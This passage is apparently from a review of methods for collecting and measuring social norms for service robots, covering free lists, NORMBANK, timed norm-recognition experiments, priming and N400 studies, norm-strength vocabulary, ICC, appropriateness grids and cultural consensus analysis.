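It is less clear that a robot's designer should take into account the order in which people list norms. *Two Indices Are Better than One* (Bimler and Uusküla, 2021) describes frequency and position as separate indicators of how prominent a term is, which indices like Smith's combine. For norms, the two are only weakly related. Malle and colleagues (2021) found that people tended to mention widely shared norms earlier, with a correlation of −0.26. People may also mention a norm early because it concerns what is most visible in the photograph or what one does first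 on arriving.

In the library table, being quiet has the latest position. If everybody had listed ten things, reading would score about 0.75 on Smith's index and being quiet about 0.11, a much wider gap than that between the 84% of people who mentioned reading and the 32% who mentioned being quiet. Yet a delivery robot in a library needs to be quiet and doesn't need to read. For a starting norm base, it seems better to keep agreement and position as separate columns, as Sarathy's team did, and not to use either to judge how important a norm is.

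### What people leave off their lists

A norm may be missing from a list because it is too obvious to mention. Only about a third of respondents wrote that one may be quiet or use the computers in a library. When the researchers showed other people the seven actions in the library column and asked whether each was allowed, 99% of the answers were yes. One cannot tell from the lists alone whether a low count means that few people accept a norm, or that everyone accepts it but few thought to write it down.

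Omitted norms are a bigger problem for robots than for human newcomers. A delivery robot needs to be told not to park across a doorway or roll over a drip line, but people who list the norms of a hospital ward have human colleagues in mind, who don't need to be told this. Such prohibitions are the least likely to be listed, because people seem to think of a prohibition mainly when somebody proposes the forbidden action.

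People phrase some prohibitions as prescriptions. For example, "Be quiet" is a natural answer to "What are you supposed to do here?", although it mostly rules things out. The gap between prescriptions and prohibitions may therefore be partly due to how English speakers phrase them.

Further differences disappear when coders merge the answers. Keddem and colleagues recommend merging in three rounds, first combining grammatical forms of a word, then synonyms, then words for similar concepts. The last round requires the most judgement. *Health Equity in the Veterans Health Administration From Veterans' Perspectives* groups "excellent doctors" with "professional in their craft", though a patient could easily think a doctor professional but not excellent.

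Small differences in how a norm is worded can change what a robot may do. Someone who whispers "hold on" into a phone is being quiet but not silent. Once coders merge "be quiet", "be silent" and "don't talk" into one norm, the robot can't learn from the lists whether whispering is acceptable.

Merging too little also distorts the results. Sarathy's team counted running and jogging separately, with 87% and 53% agreement. Counted as one activity, they would have reached between 87% and 100%, depending on how many people wrote both. No level of detail suits every purpose, so it helps to keep the original words beside the merged category. For *Perceptions of research participation among underrepresented groups*, researchers compiled a dictionary of every phrase they had placed under each term.

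### Starting from the action instead

Another way to collect norms is to give people an action and ask when it would be acceptable. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *NORMBANK* to collect about 155,000 norms for 129 settings, from buses to hospitals. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-3 suggest roles and behaviours for each setting, including behaviours nobody would expect there. Paid workers then described the circumstances in which a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected.

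The workers built these circumstances from menus of conditions. Conditions could concern a person's role or other characteristics, what else the person was doing, or the surroundings, such as the time of day or the noise level. Workers could combine conditions with "and" and "or", and add their own. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or if the person is a patient and is checking in, but not if the person is a patient rinsing in the chair.

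Adding one condition can reverse a norm. Drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista at work. Combining simpler rules does not always give the right answer. Ziems and colleagues point out that it is typically okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while actively working. People seldom include such exceptions in a free list, because they are asked about one role in one scene.

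To keep quality high, the research team required applicants to answer at least five of six test questions correctly. In one question, someone wants to record that eating shrimp is unexpected for Jews, Hindus, vegans and vegetarians, and joins the four conditions with "and". This is wrong because the rule would then apply only to a person who was all four at once. Successful applicants did trial tasks with detailed personal feedback before starting the real work, and the team later audited three random samples of 250 answers.

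Even so, when other people evaluated a sample of the entries, a majority judged only about half of them fully correct. They considered 82.5% of the situations sensible (all the conditions could hold together) and 72.9% of the conditions relevant to a human rule or expectation. Part of the reason may be that workers earned a bonus for every condition they added, which rewards padding as well as creativity. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements among evaluators to differences in knowledge and background. One evaluator apparently knew a Cambodian New Year custom of honouring ancestors and marked it as normal, while another marked it as unexpected. All the workers lived in the United States.

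The labels in *NORMBANK* also mix the descriptive and injunctive norms that a robot needs to keep apart. "Unexpected" covers whatever is forbidden or taboo, but also whatever is just very unlikely. *NORMBANK* gives this label to a barista who talks about sex and to anyone growing tomatoes outdoors in freezing weather, though only the barista is doing something taboo. "Expected" likewise covers both duties and common habits.

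The approach is still useful on a smaller scale. After nurses have listed the norms of their ward, a designer could ask them when it would be wrong to follow each one. The designer could also list everything the robot can physically do, such as stopping in a doorway, and ask when each action would be forbidden.

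## Do people bring a setting's norms to mind quickly and consistently?

People filling in a free list have up to a minute to search their memory, but a visitor entering a patient's room has to lower her voice at once. People may manage this because seeing a setting prepares them to recall its norms, even before anyone asks, much as reading "bread" makes it easier to recognise "butter". If so, they should confirm a norm faster when it belongs to the setting than when it belongs to a different one.

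Malle and colleagues (2021) expected a setting to bring its prescriptions to mind but not its prohibitions, which they think people recall only when somebody considers the forbidden action. In a test where the experimenter proposes every action, people would then have to recall each prohibition as its action came up, and the setting's own prohibitions would come to mind no faster than any others.

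### The norm recognition task

To test this, the researchers recruited 360 people through Mechanical Turk, paid them $0.75 each, and showed them four of the eight scenes they had used for the free lists. Each participant answered questions about only one type of norm (prescriptions, permissions or prohibitions). Below each picture, 14 actions appeared one at a time in random order, and the participant pressed one key for yes or another for no. Participants had no time limit and received no feedback.

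Seven of the actions were local, meaning people had often listed them for that scene. The other seven were nonlocal, taken from the lists for other scenes. In the permission version for the library, the local actions included reading and sitting, while the nonlocal ones included eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and filling boxes (from the vegetable harvest). Sarathy and colleagues left out actions that would be absurd elsewhere, such as checking out books in a public restroom.

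Of the 350 people who finished, the researchers dropped 11 because more than half of their answers took either less than 400 milliseconds, too little time to read and respond, or more than 5,000 milliseconds. They then dropped 17 who had said yes to five or fewer of their 28 local actions, assuming that these people were uncooperative or had misunderstood. This left 322 people.

| Question about | Yes to local actions | Yes to nonlocal actions | Average time for a local yes | Average time for a nonlocal yes |
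|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

As expected, people accepted almost all the prescribed and permitted actions that were local to the scene, and accepted them more than 200 milliseconds faster than nonlocal ones. They were slower to confirm prohibitions, and slowest to confirm local ones.

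The yes rates are somewhat inflated because the second exclusion removed people for not giving the expected answer. Keeping them would have lowered the overall rate for local actions from 94% to about 90%. The effect on prohibitions could be larger if most of the 17 were in the prohibition group. "Are you not allowed to do this here?" is easy to misread, since either "yes" or "no" can mean that the action is forbidden.

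Malle's team had predicted that local and nonlocal prohibitions would take equally long, and had no ready explanation for the reversal. In their ongoing replication with entirely new scenes, the two were equally slow, and they suspect that the reversal was a slight aberration. Repetition may have contributed. Participants saw each local action once, but the researchers had to reuse some nonlocal actions in several scenes, and people usually respond faster to a phrase they have already read. If repetition did speed up the nonlocal responses, the real speed advantage for local prescriptions is larger than the table shows.

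### Is it only the wording?

Awkward wording may explain only part of why people are slow to answer questions about prohibitions. "Not allowed" took about 100 milliseconds longer than "forbidden", but both wordings were slower than every wording for the other two types of norm. Awkward wording should also slow local and nonlocal answers alike, so it cannot explain why local answers were no longer faster.

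The times for "no" answers also suggest that wording is only part of the explanation. Participants took 1,443 milliseconds on average to deny that they were supposed to do something, but 1,715 to deny that they were allowed to. Malle and colleagues point out that denying permission amounts to calling the action forbidden. People were therefore slow to judge an action forbidden even when the question didn't mention a prohibition.

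### How well people tell the two kinds of action apart

A high yes rate for local actions means little by itself, because somebody who says yes to everything scores 100%. Researchers therefore use an index called d′ ("d-prime"), which compares the yes rates for the two kinds of action:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the yes rate for local actions and F is the yes rate for nonlocal ones. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who says yes to both kinds of action equally often has a d′ of 0.

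With the prescription rates in the table, d′ is z(0.95) − z(0.51), or 1.64 − 0.03, which is about 1.6. The prohibition rates have z-scores of 0.95 and 0.47, so d′ is about 0.5. Malle and colleagues report average values of 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. The prescription average is probably lower than 1.6 because they calculated d′ for each participant before averaging.

Suppose a participant saw one local and one nonlocal action and had to pick the local one. Under the usual assumptions, a participant with a d′ of 1.44 would choose correctly about 85% of the time, and one with a d′ of 0.50 about 64% of the time. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

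Malle and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty telling local prohibitions from nonlocal ones, and reject the simpler explanation that prohibitions from one scene often apply in others. But d′ can't distinguish between these explanations, because every yes to a nonlocal action is scored as a mistake. For example, people who say that running is forbidden in a boardroom as well as in a library are probably right, but their answer lowers their d′. The free lists point to the simpler explanation, since only about half of the most common prohibitions were unique to one scene.

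The simpler explanation leaves out the yes rate for local prohibitions. About one answer in six denied that an action was forbidden in a scene where other people had listed it as forbidden. The low d′ therefore seems to be due partly to prohibitions that apply widely and partly to real disagreement about what is forbidden.

### Does a fast answer mean that the norm was ready?

The average response time of 1,087 milliseconds includes reading a phrase, deciding and pressing a key. In a Dutch experiment described below, students needed around 550 milliseconds just to decide whether a string of letters was a word. By this rough comparison, people had about half a second in which they could have recalled a norm after reading the action. Speed alone therefore doesn't show that the scene had already brought the norm to mind. The evidence for that is the difference between local and nonlocal actions.

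Some of that difference may come from how hard the decisions were. Nearly everybody agreed about local prescriptions, whereas people were split almost evenly on nonlocal ones, and people generally take longer when a decision is difficult. Prohibitions don't fit this explanation, because people accepted local ones more often than nonlocal ones but took longer to do it.

Association is a more serious alternative explanation. Most people have seen many others read in libraries and hardly anyone shout there, so they would associate a picture of a library with "reading" whether or not anyone requires it, and much less with actions the library forbids. This would give prescriptions and permissions an advantage over prohibitions, the same pattern Malle and colleagues predicted for other reasons. Familiarity with the words is less of a problem, because the nonlocal actions in one scene were common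 answers for another.

The researchers compared norms with associations only in free lists, where people gave different answers to the two questions. An association between an action and a place could still speed up a yes-or-no answer. A better test would include actions that are common in a place but that nobody demands, such as eating ice cream at a beach, and actions that people demand but seldom see. If people quickly confirmed the second kind, the norm would be a more likely reason for their speed than an association.

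Participants also knew the question from the start, and the picture stayed on the screen for all 14 actions. They had time to deliberately recall the library's norms, so the task cannot show that norms come to mind before anyone asks. It would help to know whether participants already responded faster to local actions in their first answer after each picture appeared.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats association more as the way norms work than as a rival to them. Leibo and colleagues propose that people act by completing familiar patterns, as a language model does, and so answer the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" In a library, that question readily brings reading to mind, but not a list of everything that readers don't do. The theory would therefore fit the asymmetry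 well. But it isn't independent evidence that norms work automatically, because Leibo and colleagues take that as one of the facts to be explained.

### The library experiments

An older set of experiments comes closer to testing whether people think of a setting's norms without being asked about them. In the first, from *The Silence of the Library* (Aarts and Dijksterhuis, 2003), 50 Dutch undergraduates looked at a picture for 30 seconds. One group saw a library and expected to visit it afterwards. Another saw the same library but was only told to study the picture, and a third saw a railway platform and expected to visit it. None of the pictures contained people, and nobody mentioned norms.

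The students then decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were real words. Those who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 for those who had only studied it and 578 for the railway group. The three groups did not differ reliably on unrelated words.

The picture alone therefore had no detectable effect, and the norm came to mind more easily only when students meant to go to the library. Aarts and Dijksterhuis find this sensible, because a person who walks past a library on the way to lunch has no reason to whisper. The result also counts somewhat against association as the explanation, since both library groups saw the same picture. However, with about 17 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the picture alone.

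In the second experiment, 69 students read words aloud into a microphone after the same preparation. Those who expected to visit the library spoke at 83.2 decibels, those who had only studied the picture at 84.6, and the railway group at 84.5. For comparison, men and women in the experiment differed by about 3 decibels.

The third experiment is the most relevant to the norm recognition task because it linked the speed of such judgements to behaviour. Students saw a picture of an exclusive restaurant for 400 milliseconds and then judged whether words such as "well-mannered" described how one should behave there. A month later, 40 of them ate a crumbly biscuit after looking at a picture of either the restaurant or a railway platform, which they expected to visit. Those who had seen the restaurant cleared away crumbs 1.79 times on average, compared with 0.60 times for those who had seen the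 platform. In the restaurant group, students who had judged the words faster cleared crumbs more often (a correlation of −0.65 between response time and clearing), but there was no reliable relation in the railway group.

The groups in these experiments were small, and the main result of each experiment only narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. No direct replication seems to have been published. If the results did hold up, a designer could learn something about what people actually do from a yes given within one second.

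Similar experiments have not replicated well. In 1998, Dijksterhuis reported that people do better on an intelligence test after thinking about a professor than after thinking about football hooligans. Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology* describes nine experiments that failed to reproduce this. Replication Index's blog analysis *Elderly Priming* (2026) covers the best-known claim of this sort, that thoughts of old age make people move more slowly. Twelve studies supported it by 2012, but independent studies with plans registered in advance have since largely failed to find such effects.

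The follow-ups on libraries don't settle the question. Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers (2003), in *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, found that the goal of visiting a library made its norms easier to bring to mind only when people's tendency to conform was active, but two of the three researchers had also run the original experiments. Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg (2008), in *Silence and Table Manners*, reported that norms become more relevant when people plan to visit a place and when a picture of it contains people or traces of them, such as a glass of wine. Stapel was later exposed for scientific fraud, and Willem Levelt, who chaired the investigation, counted 55 fraudulent papers and serious evidence of fraud in 10 more. It would be unwise to rely on this paper even if it is not among them.

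The first library experiment is probably the most believable of the three, because it measured only how fast people recognised related words. The claims about voices and crumbs come from a kind of research that has replicated poorly.

### What brain responses add

Electrodes on the scalp can detect a reaction well before a person presses a key. When people read "I drink coffee with milk and socks", the last word produces a negative change in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds later. Researchers call this change the N400, and it occurs whenever a word doesn't fit what came before.

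Violations of social norms also produce the N400 brain response. In *How culture gets embrained*, Mu, Kitayama and colleagues (2015) found it over the central and parietal scalp in both Americans and Chinese. A typical test sentence, from *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (2026), is "Amanda is in the art museum, she is dancing". *Residential Mobility Decreases Neural Responses to Social Norm Violation* (2019) reports the response to strong violations between 250 and 450 milliseconds after the word that reveals the violation.

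People therefore seem to notice that an action is out of place much sooner than they can confirm that it is prohibited, which took them a second and a half in the norm recognition task. The two findings are compatible if people first sense that something doesn't fit and then work out whether it is forbidden. But the N400 follows the mention of an action, so it cannot show whether the museum had already brought the ban on dancing to mind. If anything, it fits the view that people deal with prohibitions when an action comes up.

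Association could again explain the result. The N400 shrinks as the association between two words grows stronger, and *Measuring brand association strength with EEG* uses this relation to study brands. People seldom associate dancing with museums, so the sentence might produce an N400 even if museums allowed dancing.

Two findings suggest that brain responses to broken norms differ from responses to other kinds of error. In the experiment by Mu and colleagues, Americans and Chinese differed in part of their response to broken norms but not in their response to sentences that made no sense. However, *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations* (2025) mentions another study that did not find this cultural difference. The 2026 paper on euphemisms cites an experiment in which words that contradicted general knowledge produced a larger N400, while breaches of moral norms instead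 produced a positive change at around 500 milliseconds. If that is right, the N400 could indicate that an action is unexpected rather than wrong.

The N400 response also depends on the person. *Influence of perceived social support on detection of social norm violation* (2024) found that violations produced a larger N400 than acceptable behaviour in people who felt they had little social support, but not in those who felt well supported. This variation makes it hard to treat the N400 as a direct measure of what a community forbids.

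### Would other scenes and people give the same results?

The recognition task used the same eight dissimilar scenes as the free lists, so it didn't test whether people can distinguish the norms of similar settings. A hospital robot may have to do this for an intensive care unit and a maternity ward. Responses also varied between the eight scenes. For permissions, Sarathy and colleagues report that people accepted 43% of the nonlocal actions in the library but 75% on the jogging path, where fewer things are forbidden.

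The results are less certain than the tiny error probabilities suggest. The researchers' model allowed for differences between participants and between scenes but not between individual actions, so a few unusually easy or difficult actions could have influenced the averages. The participants were online workers, apparently mostly American, who read English phrases under photographs. Nurses on their own ward might respond faster, and they might know its prohibitions much better than strangers know those of a pictured boardroom.

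The replication with new scenes would be the most useful check, but its full results do not seem to have appeared. *Dos and Don'ts in Social Contexts*, a conference talk (Chi, 2021), described the same contrast between prescriptions and prohibitions, but from free lists rather than timed answers. For now, it is reasonably safe to expect people to confirm a familiar place's prescriptions quickly and almost unanimously. They probably confirm its prohibitions more slowly. The explanation that people bring a prohibition to mind only when they consider the action is plausible but unproven.

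### Consequences for a robot's designers

People disagreed even about prohibitions that others had listed for the same scene, so a designer who asks staff about possible prohibitions one by one can't assume they will agree with each one. Prohibitions also carried over to other scenes more often than prescriptions did, so it makes sense to keep one shared list of prohibitions and check it in each new setting.

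The robot could load a ward's prescriptions when it enters and compare each planned action with the prohibitions before it moves. It should check all the prohibitions, even though people habitually leave most of them unexamined, because a planning program may well generate actions that would never occur to a person. A computer can also check a long list of prohibitions in far less time than a person needs to check one.

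The slower answers matter more when a person supervises the robot. People in the experiment took about a second and a half to confirm that an action was forbidden, even with nothing else to do and a finger already on the key. A robot moving at one metre per second travels a metre and a half in that time. If nurses are supposed to stop the robot from doing something wrong, it should announce what it is about to do and then wait several seconds.

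## How are the strength of a norm and agreement about it measured?

Suppose ten nurses rate how appropriate each of two visitor behaviors is on their ward, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Somebody also counts how many visitors do each. All the figures are invented.

| Behaviour | Ten ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Visitors who do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a phone call in the corridor | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 60 in 100 |
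| Bringing a dog | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1 in 100 |

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a rating and the mean. The nurses agree that phone calls are a borderline case, but half of them would turn dogs away and half would welcome them. A robot that stored only the mean would treat the two behaviours alike, and with dogs it would act on an opinion that no nurse has.

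The strength of a norm, people's agreement about it and their compliance with it are therefore three separate quantities. Malle and colleagues (2019) mention a proposal to store compliance as the margin of uncertainty around a norm's estimated strength. This would require one fewer number, but in the example the wide margin for dogs would come from the nurses' disagreement and would not measure how many visitors bring one.

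### Words for degrees of strength

People usually express the strength of a norm in words, such as "frowned upon" or "forbidden", rather than numbers. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle (2020) ran four studies to test whether English speakers rank such words in the same order. Agreement would suggest that the words mark different degrees of strength, since people would have no reason to agree on which is stronger if they were just synonyms.

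For the first study, Malle searched dictionaries and thesauruses for words that can describe an action, and had online workers rank 23 of them by strength. One group ranked words for prescriptions, and another ranked words for prohibitions. The instructions gave killing someone out of hatred as an example of something very strongly prohibited, and sitting at the back of a cinema as an example of something not prohibited. Each group's average ranks formed four distinct clusters above the words for permission.

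A ranking forces people to put one word above another even if they see no difference between them, so in the second study nearly 400 people rated words from 1 to 10 instead. The average ratings still matched the earlier average ranks almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). Malle also gave people different sets of words with a few words in common, and the shared words received nearly the same average rating in both sets.

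In the third study, 202 people imagined joining a new community and learning its norms. The study also covered words for permission. "Permitted" leaned slightly towards encouragement and "tolerated" slightly towards discouragement, with "discretionary" in between. In the fourth study, 190 people both ranked and rated eight words. Malle kept the words that were clearly distinct by both methods, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals around their averages did not overlap. This produced five steps on each side.

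| Step | Prescription | Mean rating (1 to 11) | Prohibition | Mean rating (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |
| Second | encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| Third | called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| Fourth | expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| Strongest | required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |

The confidence interval given for "frowned upon", 3.94 to 5.08, is not centred on 4.25, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. But even the upper end is well below "objectionable".

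Designers should be careful about turning the words into numbers. Dividing the means by 11 would give "forbidden" −0.96 and "frowned upon" −0.39 on a scale from −1 to +1, but this assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal, which Malle leaves open. Different people rated the two sides, so the identical means of "called for" and "unacceptable" don't show that the two demands are equally strong. A word's strength may also depend on the action it describes. "Unacceptable" noise may be a much smaller matter than an "unacceptable" medication error.

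The order of the words by strength is more certain than the distances between them, and for many purposes a robot needs only the order. For example, if every available action breaks some norm, the robot can choose an action that people frown upon over one that they forbid.

### The intraclass correlation

Malle measured agreement with a statistic called the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Ratings of words differ partly because some words are stronger than others, and partly because people answer differently about the same word. The ICC is the share of the total variation that comes from the words:

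ICC = W / (W + P + E)

W is the variance (the standard deviation squared) due to differences between words. P is the variance due to some people giving higher ratings than others overall, and E is the remaining variance, including that from disagreement about particular words and careless answers. The ICC would be 1 if everyone agreed on each word's rating, and about 0 if the ratings had nothing to do with the words.

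Malle's studies use the version called ICC(2,1), which treats the raters as a random sample and applies to a single person's answers rather than a group's average. It measures how well one randomly chosen person's answers can stand in for another's.

| Study | Task | ICC for prescriptions | ICC for prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ranking 23 words | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 2 | Rating 10 to 13 words | 0.54 | 0.60 |
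| 3 | Rating 12 or 13 words | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 4 | Ranking and rating 8 words | 0.54 to 0.69 across both types and tasks | 0.54 to 0.69 across both types and tasks |

An ICC of 0.54 means that just over half of the variation came from the words and the rest from the people. This is slightly higher than the ICCs Malle found when people judged how good or bad various morally significant acts were (0.46 for good acts and 0.51 for bad ones). Averaging the answers of a hundred people removes most of the individual variation, so the averaged order of the words can be stable even though one person's order often isn't.

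Malle then excluded people whose answers ran opposite to the group's, which raised the ICCs in the second study to 0.59 and 0.78. Excluding them is reasonable in a vocabulary task, because someone who ranks "forbidden" as the mildest prohibition has most likely read the scale backwards. It would be risky in a survey of the norms themselves, where a nurse who contradicts her colleagues may actually disagree with them.

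The ICC also depends on how varied the items are. If nurses rated 20 strict prohibitions and every answer was an 8 or a 9, they would agree almost completely, but the ICC could still be close to zero because the prohibitions hardly differ in strength. For any single norm, the standard deviation is a better guide to agreement.

### The behaviour-by-situation grid

Strength words describe norms one at a time, so to compare settings, researchers need ratings of the same behaviours in each. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) had 52 undergraduates rate 15 behaviours in each of 15 situations. The behaviours, such as running, kissing and belching, came from diaries students kept for a day. The situations included a church, a job interview and one's own room.

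An invented grid for a hospital shows what can be learned from such ratings.

| Behaviour | Staff canteen | Intensive care unit | Average for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking quietly | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Laughing aloud | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Running | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average for the situation | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The last column shows what Price and Bouffard called behavioural appropriateness, which is how acceptable a behaviour is in general. The bottom row shows situational constraint. A lower average means that the situation leaves people less freedom, so here the intensive care unit is more constraining than the canteen.

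These averages don't fully determine the cells. Running scores 3 below the overall average of 5, and intensive care scores 1 below it, so the expected rating for running in intensive care is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. The actual rating is 3, perhaps because staff there sometimes have to run to save a life. Laughing aloud should score 4 in intensive care but scores only 2. Statisticians call the difference between the actual and expected ratings an interaction, and it matters most for context-specific norms. A robot that used only the averages for each behaviour and each place would get both of these cells wrong.

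In Price and Bouffard's data, behaviours, situations and interactions each accounted for a substantial part of the variation. A second study, with 42 new participants and different measures, gave some initial support to the two concepts. In *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, Price found four clusters of situations and four of behaviours in such ratings. Some clusters of behaviours were appropriate only in certain clusters of situations. A designer could use clusters like these to guess which norms might carry over to a new setting.

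Constraint scores depend on which behaviours the researchers include. If the invented grid had included checking a patient's pulse, intensive care would have looked less constraining and the canteen more constraining. Scores can therefore be compared only between situations that people rated on the same list of behaviours.

### A modern grid with 555 cells

In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) kept the original 15 situations and extended the list of behaviours to 37, which makes 555 cells. They dropped sleeping, since a sleeping person isn't acting consciously, and added behaviours such as taking a selfie and working on a laptop. They recruited participants online in January 2023, coincidentally also 555, and tried to balance them by gender, age, education and politics.

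Rating every behaviour in every situation would have exhausted people, so most participants rated 10 behaviours in 5 situations each, on the scale from 0 to 9. The main survey left out fighting by mistake, and 150 of the participants came from an additional round in which they rated it and four other behaviours. Fighting had the lowest average score across all situations (0.71) and drinking water the highest (7.70).

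*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) lists several of the cells that are far from these averages.

| Behaviour | Average over all 15 situations | Rating in a particular situation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5.28 | 7.89 in class, 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk |
| Running | 2.45 | 5.15 in one's own room |
| Drinking water | 7.70 | 5.39 at a job interview |

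Eriksson and colleagues found that average ratings of the 37 behaviours were nearly the same in different parts of the population. Correlations between men and women, older and younger people, people with and without a college degree, and liberals and conservatives were all between 0.97 and 0.99. But the averages of large groups can agree closely even if the individuals in each group disagree. Correlations also don't reflect overall differences in level. If conservatives had rated every behaviour two points lower than liberals did, the correlation would have been just as high.

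The standard error of each cell gives a better idea of how much individuals disagreed. It measures the uncertainty of an average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings. Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per cell and a median standard error of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 in a typical cell. The standard errors range from 0.04 to 0.53, which with 40 ratings would mean standard deviations from about 0.25, or near unanimity, to about 3.4, not much less than the standard deviation for the dog on the invented ward.

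Because of this spread, few people are close to the average on every cell. Predictions from OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, since retired, were closer to the averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. The comparison favours the model, because the researchers asked it to predict the average and let it use decimals, while people gave their own ratings in whole numbers. Even after the researchers rounded its predictions, the model came closer than 553 of the participants. A designer who wants only the average could start from such predictions, but they don't show whether people agree, and some are badly wrong. For example, the model predicted 2.73 for reading in church, but people's average rating was 6.43.

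Appropriateness is also different from the strength of a demand. A high rating for reading in class could mean that pupils may read or that they must. On Malle's scale, permission is in the middle and prescriptions are at one end, but on the appropriateness scale both are near the top. Eriksson and colleagues deliberately left out clearly obligatory behaviours, but a hospital would need to include them. One remedy is to have people also rate not doing the behaviour. If nurses find it appropriate to wash their hands before touching a patient and very inappropriate not to, washing is required, but if they find both appropriate, it is optional. Appropriateness ratings also work across countries, as in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which covers 150 norms in 90 societies.

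### Estimating the shared answers from agreement alone

An average gives every respondent equal weight, although a nurse who has worked on a ward for ten years probably knows its norms better than one who has just started. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a method for anthropologists who know neither the right answers to their questions nor which informants to trust. It works because people who know an answer give the same one, while those who have to guess match others only by chance. Tennis players, for example, should agree about the rules of tennis more than non-players do.

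The model assumes that each question has one correct answer for everybody and that people answer independently of each other. It also assumes that all questions are equally difficult, so each person has a fixed probability D of knowing any given answer. Romney and colleagues call D the person's cultural competence. When people don't know, they choose at random among the L possible answers. The probability that two people give the same answer is then:

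P(match) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

The first term is the probability that both people know the answer. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and the guess matches the other person's answer with probability 1/L.

Suppose three nurses answer 100 yes-or-no questions about what visitors may do. The first and second give the same answer to 86 questions, the first and third to 77, and the second and third to 74. With two possible answers, the formula can be rearranged to D₁D₂ = 2 × P(match) − 1. The three products are therefore:

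- D₁D₂ = 0.72
- D₁D₃ = 0.54
- D₂D₃ = 0.48

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.81, so D₁ is 0.9. It follows that D₂ is 0.8 and D₃ is 0.6. This calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers. With more than three people, there are more equations than unknowns, and because of chance variation in the answers, usually no set of values satisfies them all exactly. A computer therefore finds the values that fit best.

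The next step is to weigh the answers using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities with evidence. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, a person's yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by (1 + D)/(1 − D). This factor is 19 for the first nurse, 9 for the second and 4 for the third. If the first nurse says no and the other two say yes, the odds are 9 × 4 to 19 in favour of yes, so the majority's answer is still more likely, with a probability of about 65%. If all three say yes, the odds are 684 to 1.

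Romney and colleagues tested the method on 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge, which 41 students answered. The competence estimates, calculated from agreement alone, correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, after a correction for guessing. The method recovered the right answer to every question except one, because most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. With only four students, two of whom knew very little, it got 37 of the 40 answers right.

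Unlike film trivia, norms have no reference book. The method recovers what people jointly believe, which for a norm is usually close to what the designer wants. Like the Krupka-Weber task, though, it cannot detect when a whole ward is wrong about what colleagues think. The 1986 version also cannot estimate how strong a norm is, because it handles questions with a single correct answer, not ratings.

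### Do the respondents share one set of norms?

The estimates make sense only if the respondents share one set of answers. Romney and colleagues check this with factor analysis, which breaks down the table of matches into a few underlying patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement between people the pattern accounts for. If people differ only in how much they know, the first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and the rest should be small. Everyone should also have a positive value on the first pattern, because a person's level of knowledge can't be negative.

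In the general knowledge test, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five to one. The researchers then applied the check in a Guatemalan town, where 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. The first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. The average competence was 0.82, and all 24 people agreed, for example, that measles is contagious and arthritis is not.

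When 23 people classified the same diseases as needing hot or cold remedies, the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20% of the variation, and 11 people had negative values on the first. To check whether the town had two separate traditions, the researchers analysed the 12 people with positive values separately, but those 12 did not agree with one another either. People in the town evidently knew the idea of hot and cold remedies but did not agree on which diseases needed which.

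On a ward, the check could show that day and night staff follow different norms about noise, in which case a single list for both shifts would be a mistake. The check is less reliable for individual norms. The ratio can be good across 40 questions even if respondents are deeply split over one of them, and Romney and colleagues advise against relying too much on the inferred answer to any single question. The designer should therefore still look at the spread of answers for each norm.

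People's answering habits can also distort the result. The basic model assumes that people who don't know an answer are equally likely to guess yes or no. If unsure nurses tend to answer "yes, that's forbidden" out of caution, their answers will match more often, and the model will overestimate how much they know. Romney and colleagues recommend comparing the results with those of a second method, based on covariance, which this bias does not affect.

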